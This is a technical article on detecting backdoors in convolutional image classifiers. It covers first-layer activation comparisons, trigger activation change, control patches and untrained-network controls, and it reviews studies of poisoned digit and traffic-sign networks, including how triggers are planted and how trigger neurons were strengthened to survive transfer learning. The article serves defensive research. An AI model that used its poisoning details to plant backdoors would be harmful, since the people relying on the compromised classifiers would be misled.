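Averaging over only the nine reachable positions makes the numbers 64 times larger but doesn't change their ratio. The local average also makes networks with different image sizes easier to compare, because the whole-map average for the same small trigger shrinks as the image grows. Neither average separates the two filters as well as the peak does, so the inspector should report the peak, the local average and the number of positions that changed.

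Each response also needs a baseline from the same filter on clean images, such as the 99th percentile of its activations. The ratio of the two is a convenient score, but it is undefined if the filter outputs only zeros on clean images. Dividing by the standard deviation of the pre-ReLU activations instead can make the response to the trigger look ordinary. The trigger-dedicated filter gives −6.1 over an all-white patch, for example, and large negative values like this inflate the standard deviation even though ReLU sets them to zero. Reporting the response and the baseline side by side is simpler.

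### Trigger activation change and BackdoorBench's tools

Trigger activation change combines the difference maps from many images into one number per channel:

$$\text{TAC}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(r,c)\in S}\Big|\,A_j(\hat{x}_i)(r,c) - A_j(x_i)(r,c)\,\Big|$$

$N$ is the number of images, and $S$ is the set of positions to average over. This is the ordinary definition if $S$ covers the whole map, and a local version if $S$ covers only the positions the trigger can reach. The last two rows of the table above give the local and whole-map values for the two invented filters. The absolute value has to come before the averaging, because otherwise a filter that rises by 0.3 on one image and falls by 0.3 at the same position on the next would score zero.

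Averaging activation changes over images makes sense if the trigger affects the same channels in each image. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) relies on earlier evidence that this tends to happen in a network's intermediate layers. An inspector who tests a suspected trigger measures the change that trigger causes, which may differ from the change caused by the real one.

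*Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* introduced the measure with an experiment on a backdoored ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers. In some layers, a few channels had values far above the rest. The experiment as described ran only the backdoored network, with and without the trigger, so it doesn't show whether some channels of a benign ResNet-18 would also stand out with that trigger. Running the benign model with and without the trigger would test this.

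BackdoorBench is a public collection of attacks, defences and 18 analysis tools, five of which deal directly with activations. Its documentation page, *Analysis Tools*, also lists which data each tool accepts.

| Tool | What it computes | Data it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Map | The output of a chosen layer for one image | Clean and backdoored |
| Neuron Activation | The average activation of each neuron over a batch of images | Backdoored only |
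| Trigger Activation Change | The average absolute change per neuron between images with and without the trigger | Backdoored only |
| Activated Image | The images that activate chosen neurons most, with poisoned ones marked in red | Clean and backdoored |
| Activation Distribution | The classes of the images that activate a neuron most | Clean and backdoored |

None of these tools performs the four-run comparison by itself. Feature Map produces the activation maps, but the user has to subtract them. Trigger Activation Change does the subtraction for a backdoored model, but the software can load only clean data for a benign model trained with BackdoorBench. The user therefore needs their own code to run triggered images through the benign model.

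Most of the activation tools sample 5,000 images, by default from the backdoored training set. Test images are better, particularly for measuring attack success rate, because a network may produce the attacker's output more reliably on poisoned images it saw in training.

### Control patches and moved triggers

A strong response to the trigger might only mean that the filter responds strongly to any small, bright patch. To check this, the inspector stamps other patterns on the same images, changing the same number of pixels and shifting brightness by the same amount. The change in brightness has to match, rather than the brightness of the patch, because a white patch alters a dark background far more than a light one.

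One control patch is not enough. Suppose the suspected trigger is a white bar three pixels tall and one wide, and the control is the same bar on its side. In the middle of a black image, the upright-stroke filter with a bias of −0.05 gives at most 3 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.85 for the upright bar and at most 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05 for the bar on its side. An ordinary filter can respond 17 times as strongly to a trigger as to a control of equal size and contrast, just because of orientation. The controls should include many shapes, and the benign models should receive the same ones.

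With 99 random control patterns, the inspector can rank the trigger's response among 100. If the trigger is no different from the controls, it will rank first about once in 100 times for any one filter. But if the inspector tests 16 filters separately, and they behave independently, the chance that the trigger ranks first for at least one is about 15%. To keep the chance at one in 100, the inspector can take each pattern's largest response across all the filters and rank those.

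Another check is to move the trigger, because the first-layer response should move with it. If the white pixel moves from the corner to the middle of a black image, the ordinary filter's bar grows from three positions to five, because all five weights in its middle column can now cover the pixel. Neither filter's peak value changes. Any other difference suggests that the background has changed or the set-up has an error.

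The inspector should also measure the attack success rate at each new position, since a trigger can fail when moved. Wu and colleagues trained networks with a small patch trigger in one position and tested them with the patch in other positions. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the trigger in the top left corner also worked with it in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. They did not find this same-row pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Switching off a channel (ablation) tests more directly whether the attack depends on that channel's response.

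### Untrained networks as a control

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows how much of a response arises without learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to saliency maps, heatmaps that estimate how much each pixel matters to the output. If a method produces much the same map for a trained network and an untrained one of the same design, the map cannot be showing what the network learned.

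"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested saliency methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output down to the first layer, and comparing the maps along the way. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced nearly the same picture even when all the weights were random. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and a person comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed the change, although the rank correlation between the signed maps had fallen to zero almost immediately.

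One of their simplest examples is close to a first-layer inspection. They applied a single random 3×3 filter, then ReLU, and summed the results. Several saliency methods behaved like edge detectors on this model and produced a plausible picture of the object, even though the filter was untrained.

Later weights do not affect first-layer activation maps, so the inspector only has to randomise the first layer. The inspector can quickly draw thousands of random filters and record their responses to the trigger and to clean images. Trained weights can be larger than randomly initialised ones, so the inspector should compare each filter's response to the trigger relative to its response to clean images, rather than its raw size.

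Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, to see which maps depended on the link between images and classes. A researcher who plants the backdoor can adapt this test by training a second network with the trigger stamped on the same share of images, but spread over all the classes and with the correct labels. This network is exposed to the trigger as often as the backdoored one, but its training data doesn't tie the trigger to a particular output. If both first layers respond equally strongly to the trigger, the response is not specific to the attack.

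Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticised the choice of images in these tests. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. Since this is the correct map for the trained network, the similarity is not evidence about the method's quality. They designed tasks in which the correct maps would differ, including one that joined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, passed this version by highlighting the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for the untrained one. They accept that a useful map must depend on the model, but suspect that the check is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

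The same problem affects a triggered digit. The trigger is the only change to the image, so every network that responds to it does so in the same place, and a shared location isn't evidence of a backdoor. A more demanding test puts the trigger and a control patch in different parts of one image. A filter that responds to any bright patch activates at both, while a filter dedicated to the trigger activates only there. The trigger needs some shape for this test to work, because a first-layer filter can't distinguish one isolated white pixel from another.

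The inspector should choose a numerical measure of similarity before looking at the maps, because choosing afterwards would make it easy to pick the one that gives the expected answer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports both rank correlation and Pearson correlation for its randomisation check, and the maps were more alike by Pearson correlation.

### A record sheet for the inspection

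The right-hand column uses values from the invented one-pixel example where available. For each channel, the ordinary filter comes first and the trigger-dedicated filter second.

| Entry | What to write down | One-pixel example |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Architecture, data and preprocessing; number of benign models and their seeds; any shared checkpoint | 16 filters of 5×5, no padding |
| Images | Source and number; whether either model trained on them | Digits with a black corner |
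| Trigger | Pattern, position and change in each pixel; known or suspected | One white pixel at row 25, column 25; change of 1 |
| Predictions | Clean accuracy and attack success rate for both models | To be measured |
| Reach | Positions the trigger can affect; largest change anywhere else | 9 of 576; 0 |
| Peak change before ReLU | Median, with 5th and 95th percentiles over images | 0.3; 1.2 |
| Peak change after ReLU | The same | 0.25; 1.1 |
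| Clean response after ReLU | 99th percentile for the same channel | To be measured; on a thin upright stroke, 1.45 and 0 |
| Trigger activation change | Local value and whole-map value | 0.083 and 0.0013; 0.122 and 0.0019 |
| Channel match | Partner in each benign model and the correlation, or "none" | To be measured |
| Display | Limits of the shared scale | −1.1 to 1.1 |
| Controls | Trigger's rank among control patches; results for moved triggers and random filters | Peaks unchanged in the middle of the image |
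| Benign range | Lowest and highest score among the benign models, with the suspect model's score | To be measured |

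## First-layer evidence in backdoored digit and traffic-sign classifiers

The idea that a backdoor can appear as a dedicated filter in the first layer goes back to Gu and colleagues. They reported such filters in two digit classifiers but found none in traffic-sign classifiers. Neither analysis included the four-run comparison described above.

### The digit experiments

The digit experiments used the 16-filter network. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a pattern of bright pixels in the same place. With the single pixel, Gu and colleagues first trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%. The error on clean images ranged from 0.05 percentage points below the benign model's to 0.17 points above it.

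They then tried an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger raises every digit by one.

| Error (%) | Benign model, clean | Backdoored model, clean | Backdoored model, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten digits | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Best digit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Worst digit | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

More than 99% of triggered digits received the label the attacker wanted. The backdoored model's clean error was 0.02 percentage points lower, but this difference is too small to be meaningful, since it amounts to two images on a test set of the usual 10,000 digits.

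In the all-to-all attack, later layers must combine the trigger with evidence about the digit, and a first-layer filter can supply only the trigger signal. Suppose instead that the trigger added a fixed amount to each of the ten digit scores. To turn a confident 0 into a 1, it would have to add more to the score for 1 than to the score for 0. To turn a 1 into a 2, it would have to add more to 2 than to 1, and so on up to 9. If 9 becomes 0, it would also have to add more to 0 than to 9, which is impossible because the earlier steps require it to add more to 9 than to 0.

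The attack already worked when 10% of the images were poisoned. Raising that share to 33% and then 50% increased the error on clean images and reduced the error on triggered images.

### What the filter pictures show

To see how the network did this, Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer weights of two all-to-all networks, one for each trigger. They highlighted some filters in each and wrote that both networks "appear to have learned convolutional filters dedicated to recognizing backdoors."

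The evidence for this is how the weights look. The paper gives no numerical rule for calling a filter dedicated, and it shows no first-layer activation maps, so a reader can't see how strongly the highlighted filters responded to the trigger or to ordinary strokes. It also doesn't show the benign model's filters beside the highlighted ones, although the researchers had trained that model. They did not switch off the highlighted filters to see whether the attack success rate fell.

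The most serious gap is the missing filters from the benign network, because without them we can't tell how unusual the highlighted filters were. A filter with one large positive weight surrounded by negative ones would be well suited to detecting the single-pixel trigger, but it could also help a benign network find the ends of strokes.

Their reading is still plausible, because the conditions were close to ideal for a first-layer detector. The trigger always had the same appearance and position, the corner was dark in every clean image, and a 5×5 filter can easily represent one bright pixel.

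### Traffic signs

The second set of experiments used photographs from a car-mounted camera. The network, Faster R-CNN, finds the signs in a photograph and classifies each one. Its first layer has 96 colour filters of 7×7 pixels. The training data contained 8,612 images of American signs in three classes: stop, speed-limit and warning signs.

Gu and colleagues used three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They scaled the trigger to the sign in each training photograph but could not match the sign's angle, because the data didn't record it. In the main attack, they trained the network to classify a stop sign with a trigger as a speed-limit sign.

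| Trigger used in training | Average clean accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs (%) | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (benign model) | 90.0 | 88.3 | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The attack worked, and average clean accuracy fell by less than 3 points. However, the bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, which a customer who checked each class separately might have noticed. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a photograph. In that single photograph, the network labelled the stop sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

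A second attack aimed to make the network output a random wrong class. With the yellow square, accuracy fell from 86.4% on clean images to 1.3% on triggered ones. The researchers also ran the triggered images through the benign model, and the square lowered its accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% even without a backdoor. This is the right kind of control, but it covers predictions rather than activations.

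Gu and colleagues found nothing like the highlighted digit filters in the filter pictures from the traffic-sign networks. They suggest this is partly because the signs, and so the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles. A single small filter can't match them all. Later layers usually combine the first layer's edges and patches of colour into larger shapes, so the network may build its trigger detector the same way.

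This account fits how convolutional networks generally work, but the paper doesn't test it. A direct test would be to train the same network with the sticker at one fixed size and angle and see whether a dedicated filter appeared. Other differences between the experiments could also explain the result. The stickers were probably much larger than one filter, at least on nearby signs. The usual edge and colour filters may respond to a yellow square well enough that training is unlikely to produce a new one.

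Failing to find a dedicated filter by eye also does not prove that the networks lacked one, because it may not have looked unusual. Either way, these networks misread more than 90% of stop signs carrying the trigger, so an inspector who cleared them because their first-layer filters looked ordinary would have been wrong.

### Neurons in the last convolutional layer

The trigger was much easier to find in the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, than in the first. Gu and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over clean images and over triggered ones, then subtracted the clean average from the triggered one. For the network with randomly chosen wrong labels, the difference showed three distinct groups of neurons that seemed to respond only to the trigger, while the activations of the other neurons hardly changed.

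In the digit study, the researchers argued that dedicated first-layer filters suggest a sparse code for the trigger in deeper layers, meaning that only a few neurons carry it. They offered the traffic-sign analysis as confirmation. That analysis does support a sparse code in a deep layer, but they found no dedicated first-layer filters in the traffic-sign network. A network can apparently have a sparse deep code without such filters, so we can infer little about the first layer from the deep neurons.

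The paper describes these neurons as active "if and only if" the trigger is present, but average activations can't establish that this holds for every image. The paper also doesn't show the corresponding activations from a benign network, where some neurons might also respond to a yellow square.

The researchers used a transfer-learning experiment to test whether these neurons mattered. In transfer learning, a user adapts a trained network to a new task. Here, the user keeps all the convolutional layers of the backdoored American network and retrains only the fully connected layers, on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. The Swedish network's first-layer activation maps are therefore identical to the American one's.

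The Swedish network retrained from the backdoored American one correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of triggered ones. A Swedish network retrained from the benign American one correctly classified 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor thus survived retraining in a weaker form, and the same groups of neurons still responded to the trigger.

To strengthen the backdoor, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the three groups by a factor $k$ before the user's retraining. The last column below is the difference between the two accuracies they report.

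| Factor $k$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Triggered accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

Triggered accuracy fell faster than clean accuracy as the strengthening factor rose to 50, which is good evidence that these neurons help the trigger cause misclassifications. Beyond 50, the two fell together. The paper highlights a factor of 20, where it reports a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but its table shows clean accuracy at that factor 4.4 points below the benign Swedish network's and 6.6 points below the unstrengthened backdoored network's.

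The loss of accuracy on clean images also complicates the claim that the neurons respond only to the trigger. If they had been inactive on clean images at every value of $k$, strengthening them would not have changed clean accuracy. Either they were already slightly active on some clean images, or multiplying the weights without the biases activated them. For example, a neuron with a weighted input of 0.1 and a bias of −0.5 gives 0 after ReLU. Multiplying its weights by 10 raises the weighted input to 1, so the neuron gives 0.5. Strengthening an equal number of other neurons would have been a useful control for how much of the accuracy loss comes from the change in scale alone.

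There was no such experiment on the highlighted digit filters, so the only evidence for these better-known first-layer filters is their appearance, whereas there is some causal evidence for the last-layer neurons.

### When training favours a separate trigger feature

The two case studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) approaches the question with a network simple enough to analyse mathematically.

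Their two-layer network separates two classes. Each image consists of non-overlapping patches. One patch contains a useful feature, drawn from $K$ equally common ones, and the others contain noise. The attacker replaces one noise patch with a fixed trigger and changes the label. Only the first layer learns, since the second just adds up the filters' outputs, so anything this network learns about the trigger must be in its first-layer filters.

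Write the trigger as a list of pixel values $v$. Its strength is the length $\lVert v\rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared values, and $\rho$ is the share of training images that carry it. Let $g$ be one filter's response to the trigger, the sum of its weights times the trigger's pixels. Early in training, with constants left out, this response grows at the rate

$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx \rho\,\lVert v\rVert^2\, g^2$$

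More poisoned images, a stronger trigger and a larger existing response all speed up learning. The initial response is proportional to $\sigma_0\lVert v\rVert$, where $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the random starting weights. Solving the equation from there gives the time until the filter responds clearly to the trigger. The same steps work for an ordinary feature $u$, which appears in only one image in $K$:

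$$T_{\text{trigger}} \approx \frac{1}{\rho\,\sigma_0\,\lVert v\rVert^3} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{feature}} \approx \frac{K}{(1-\rho)\,\sigma_0\,\lVert u\rVert^3}$$

When the poisoned share is small, the network learns the trigger well before the ordinary features if

$$\rho\,K\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)^3 \gg 1$$

Suppose there are 50 ordinary features, so each appears in about 2% of the images. A trigger of equal strength in 10% of the images gives a value of 5. If the trigger is half as strong, the value drops to 0.6. The value depends on how common and how strong the trigger is compared with any one ordinary feature, so a small share of poisoned images can be enough. The trigger also has to differ from the ordinary features. The main theorem assumes the trigger's inner product with each of them is zero, so that learning one does not interfere with learning another.

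This may help to explain the traffic-sign results. The theory assumes one fixed trigger pattern, but a sticker that appears at ten sizes gives a small filter about ten patterns to learn, each in about a tenth of the poisoned images. The sticker's edges also resemble other edges in the photograph. Li and Liu don't analyse this case, so the connection is only suggestive.

The experiments used ordinary networks, including a LeNet-5 trained to tell the digits 0 and 5 apart. The trigger was blended into the image at a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With 6,000 training images, the attack success rates were as follows.

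| Attack success rate (%) | 1% poisoned | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Strength 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 96.86 | 99.22 |
| Strength 0.75 | 0.34 | 75.11 | 97.87 | 98.77 | 99.66 |
| Strength 1 | 0.34 | 94.06 | 98.88 | 99.22 | 99.66 |

The attack goes from almost complete failure to almost complete success over a narrow range of poisoned shares of the training data, while clean accuracy stays between 99.4% and 99.7%. A weaker trigger needs a larger share. At full strength, the success rate first passed 50% somewhere between 1% and 2% poisoned, and at half strength between 5% and 6%, so halving the strength multiplied the necessary share by between 2.5 and 6. The formula above predicts a factor of eight because it uses the cube of the trigger's strength. The cube comes from the network's unusual non-linear function, which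 grows with the third power of small inputs, so the formula should not be applied to a ReLU network. The paper's formal theorem uses the square of the trigger's strength, which would give a factor of four.

The size of the training set also mattered. With 120 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 1% of the time when the set had 2,000 images, 86% when it had 4,000, and 84% when it had 6,000. Li and Liu conclude that larger training sets need a smaller share of poisoned images. But they trained every network for 80 passes through the data, so the networks with larger sets probably also had more weight updates in which to learn the trigger.

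In a second test, a deeper network learned to distinguish aeroplanes from birds, with 5% of the images poisoned. Over the first five passes, the error on poisoned images fell faster than the error on clean ones, as the theory predicts.

The theory helps explain when a network learns the trigger as a separate feature, but not where a deeper network stores it. The theoretical network can learn the trigger only in its first layer because no other layer is trainable, but a network with several trainable layers could learn it in any of them. The experiments don't identify the layer either, because Li and Liu examined the inputs to each network's final layer and did not look at first-layer filters.

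### Published comparisons with a benign model

The obvious next step is to show the first-layer activation maps of a benign and a backdoored network side by side, for the same image with and without the trigger. Published examples seem to be very rare, if there are any. Several studies come close, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

*Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks* (2021) has the best set of benign models. The researchers trained 70 benign and 70 backdoored networks of the same design on handwritten digits and gave all 140 the same mixture of clean and triggered images. They then measured how closely the activations of different neurons rose and fell together. In the backdoored networks, some neurons in early layers were strongly linked to neurons close to the output. The benign networks had almost no such links. The paper attributes these links to a shortcut in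 which early neurons detect the trigger and late neurons depend heavily on them. This suggests that early layers can matter to a backdoor, but the map of one early channel would not show the difference, because it lies in the link between layers.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) compares activation patterns for one class of road sign, with and without the trigger, at each step of a deep residual network. Some triggers were polygons and others were Instagram photo effects. Both kinds were visible in the first convolution and the steps just after it. A photo effect recolours the whole image, though, so it would change the first layer's output in a benign network too.

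*UNIT* (2024) compares one benign network with networks backdoored by 11 different attacks, but in the twelfth layer. It plots only the 1% of neurons that mattered most for triggered images. In the benign network, clean and triggered images were indistinguishable on this plot. This is a useful control for the twelfth layer, but the two kinds of image might well be distinguishable in the first layer, even in a benign network.

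Pictures of activation maps tend to come from the last convolutional layer. *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows 128 channels of a backdoored network with and without the trigger, and *SoK* (2023) does the same for an AlexNet. Later work on other architectures has gone further in testing whether activation patterns cause the backdoor behavior. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) averaged the differences between triggered and clean activations, then removed the resulting pattern from the networks' weights, which reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%.

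Three student theses on related subjects focus on something other than the simple side-by-side picture. Belluomini, at the University of Padua, studied neuron activations in backdoored models and found that last-layer activations varied widely when the trigger was present. Petrov's *Applying Heat Maps on a Traffic Sign Detection Case Study* (2023) examined how heatmaps such as Grad-CAM affect attempts to remove backdoors from traffic-sign models.

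*Data Poisoning attacks in Machine Learning* (Song, 2025) uses a benign and a backdoored network of the same design, with a known trigger, a 5×5 pale square in the corner of each image. The backdoored network reached about 84% clean accuracy and a 98% attack success rate. This setup is sufficient for comparing first-layer activation maps, but the thesis reports accuracy curves and tables of predicted classes for these networks, and no activation maps.

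## Choosing the layer to inspect

An inspector can apply the four-run comparison to any layer. The trigger's effect is easiest to see and locate in an early layer, but a change in a late layer is more likely to affect the prediction.

### Spatial detail and closeness to the decision

A first-layer difference map keeps the trigger's position, because each value depends on one small patch of pixels. Later layers lose this detail quickly. The table lists how many positions one changed pixel can affect at each stage of the digit network.

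| Stage | Grid | Pixel near the corner (row 25, column 25) | Pixel in the middle (row 13, column 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer maps | 24×24 | 9 of 576 | 25 of 576 |
| After the first averaging | 12×12 | 4 of 144 | 9 of 144 |
| Second-layer maps | 8×8 | 4 of 64 | 49 of 64 |
| After the second averaging | 4×4 | 1 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

A pixel in the middle of the image can affect three quarters of a second-layer map, so a bright area in that map hardly narrows down where the trigger is. Each second-layer channel also combines all 16 first-layer maps, so its weights no longer form a simple picture of what it responds to.

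The advantage of a late layer is that fewer steps separate it from the prediction. Let $h_k$ be the activations of the last hidden layer. The score for class $c$ is

$$\text{score}_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,h_k$$

If the trigger raises one activation in the last hidden layer by 2, and that activation's weight for class $c$ is 0.5, the increase adds exactly 1 to the score for $c$. A first-layer activation has no such fixed effect, because its influence depends on all the weights and ReLU steps that follow. However, the inspector can calculate exactly how the pixels produced a first-layer value before ReLU.

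Benign models almost always respond to a visible trigger in the first layer, but their later layers can discard that response. A deep-layer response that benign models lack is therefore better evidence of a backdoor than a first-layer response they share. In the traffic-sign networks described above, Gu and colleagues found trigger neurons in the last convolutional layer but no filters dedicated to the trigger in the first.

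### A small trigger that failed and a larger one that worked

*SoK* tested square triggers of different sizes, positions and colours on AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Its pictures of AlexNet's last convolutional layer use one CIFAR-10 image with a black square in the bottom right corner. The researchers enlarged the images to 128×128 pixels, so a square 4% as wide as the image covers about 5×5 pixels and one 8% as wide covers about 10×10.

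With 1% of the training images poisoned, the small square's attack success rate stayed below 20%, and the network labelled the example image a cat instead of the target, an aeroplane. The larger square had a high success rate, and the network labelled the same image an aeroplane. The paper points out that the differences between the clean and triggered maps also look dissimilar for the two sizes.

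That dissimilarity may not come from the backdoor, because the larger square covers four times the area and would probably change the maps more in a benign AlexNet too. The paper also describes AlexNet's convolutional layers as frozen during training in some passages and trainable in others. If they were frozen, the filters that produced the pictured maps learned nothing from the trigger, and the maps differ only because one square is bigger. Running both squares through one of the study's clean AlexNets would show whether the dissimilarity depends on the backdoor.

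In a separate experiment, the researchers tested how much of AlexNet had to be trainable for it to learn the backdoor. With only the last layer trainable, the attack success rate was close to 0%. They then unfroze the network's parameters step by step, counting down from 14 to 0, and in most settings the success rate rose sharply at the "7th parameter".

This number refers to a parameter rather than to the seventh layer. In PyTorch, a parameter is usually a single array, such as a layer's weights or its biases, so one layer often has two. The paper doesn't list which array each number refers to. It associates the rise with unfreezing the whole classifier module, the group of fully connected layers at the end, but the index alone isn't enough to confirm that. The experiment measures how much of the network must be free to change, not where a trained network represents the trigger.

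The other three designs provide clearer evidence about the first layer because their convolutional filters stayed frozen. Only the last fully connected layer and batch normalisation were trainable, but backdoors still worked. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, for example, widening a black corner square from 6% to 8% raised ResNet's attack success rate from 40% to more than 90%. The first-layer filters in such a network are identical to those in the public network it started from, so a picture of them cannot reveal the backdoor. Activation maps taken after batch normalisation could still differ from the public network's.

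The study also compared Grad-CAM heatmaps from clean and backdoored networks, using an 8% black square in the top left corner as the trigger. Adding the square barely changed the heatmaps of the clean GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG, but in the backdoored versions the highlighted region moved to the square. A first-layer map would probably have shown a response to the square in both the clean and backdoored networks. AlexNet's heatmaps, however, covered the whole image even in the backdoored network with the trigger present, so an inspector relying on the late-layer heatmap would have missed that backdoor.

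### Where poisoned and benign images differ most

The most revealing layer isn't always the last convolutional layer, though that is a common choice. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li) compares ordinary images of the target class with poisoned images from other classes that a backdoored network assigns to the target class. The network gives both groups the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ at some layer.

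To measure this, they averaged the activations of benign target-class images at each layer. They then flattened a test image's activations at that layer into a vector and calculated its cosine similarity to the average.

In tests of six attacks on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the gap between benign and poisoned images widened with depth until a layer in the second half of the network. After that layer, the poisoned images moved closer to the target class. In the MobileNetV2 trained on traffic signs and attacked with a BadNets patch, the two groups looked similar again by the last layer before the classifier, so checking only that layer would have missed most of the difference.

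An inspector can find the revealing layer without any poisoned images. The method looks for the layer where benign images' similarity to their own class average rises most, which the paper calls the layer of interest. The largest gap tends to occur there or in one of the two layers before it. For example, suppose the average benign similarities in layers 4 to 8 of an eight-layer network are 0.50, 0.54, 0.61, 0.85 and 0.90. The biggest rise is from layer 6 to layer 7, so layer 7 is the layer of interest, and the method uses layers 5, 6 and 7.

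For each new image, the detector adds up the similarities at those three layers and flags the image if the sum is too far below the benign average. In the example, the average sum is 0.54 + 0.61 + 0.85 = 2.00. If the standard deviation is 0.10, the paper's suggested threshold of 2.5 standard deviations flags any image with a sum below 1.75.

| Average over six attacks (%) | CIFAR-10, poisoned images caught | CIFAR-10, false alarms | GTSRB, poisoned images caught | GTSRB, false alarms |
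|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three selected layers | 98.1 | 1.3 | 100.0 | 5.9 |
| Activation clustering | 96.9 | 31.8 | 24.7 | 12.3 |
| SCAn | 79.9 | 1.6 | 45.6 | 6.6 |

Activation clustering and SCAn, two earlier detectors, examine the layer before the fully connected layers. The large difference on traffic signs is consistent with that layer being a poor choice there. The methods also differ in other ways, but Jebreel and colleagues report that their method of selecting a layer also improved existing detectors.

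The detector decides whether an individual image is poisoned, on the assumption that the network might be backdoored. The table contains no test of how well the detector separates backdoored networks from benign ones. The search for the layer of interest also covers only the second half of the network, so it excludes the first layer.

Cosine similarity would understate the trigger's effect on the first layer anyway. In the digit network, the one-pixel trigger can change at most 9 positions in each of 16 maps, which is 144 of 9,216 activations, or 1.6%. The rest depend only on the digit and normally dominate the cosine similarity. A filter may therefore have responded to the trigger even if the first-layer gap is small, and an inspector who knows where the trigger is can still see a strong local response there.

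### How far trigger features overlap with the target class

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, measured a similar overlap at four depths. For each class, they learned a mask that selects its intrinsic features, the activations the network needs to recognise ordinary images of that class. They then used the mask to calculate the average cosine similarity between triggered images from other classes and clean images of the target class, counting negative values as zero.

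The networks were ResNet-18 and its variant PreActResNet-18, both convolutional and trained on CIFAR-10. In each pair below, the first number is the overlap for triggered images, and the second is the overlap among clean target-class images. The last column shows the overlap for clean images from other classes. Its values come from a separate table in the paper, and the target-class values in that table match those for layer 17.

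| Attack | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 13 | Layer 17 | Other classes, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (3×3 patch) | 0.38 / 0.46 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Faint chessboard | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.31 |
| One pixel | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Blended patch | 0.39 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.22 / 0.34 | 0.21 / 0.52 | 0.28 |
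| Label-consistent | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.77 | 0.29 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.33 / 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Input-aware | 0.23 / 0.26 | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Bpp (fewer colours) | 0.17 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.46 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.26 |

In seven of the eight attacks, the gap between the two overlaps is widest at layer 17. The gap for the one-pixel trigger grows from 0.02 to 0.44. Part of this growth is unrelated to the trigger, because deeper layers also separate ordinary images of different classes more clearly.

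The last column helps to isolate the trigger's effect. For six of the attacks, adding the trigger lowered the overlap at layer 17 by no more than 0.07. The networks still assigned most of these triggered images to the target class, so the trigger must have raised that class's score mainly through other features. For the input-aware and Bpp attacks, the trigger raised the overlap by 0.34 and 0.37, which suggests that it partly imitated the target class.

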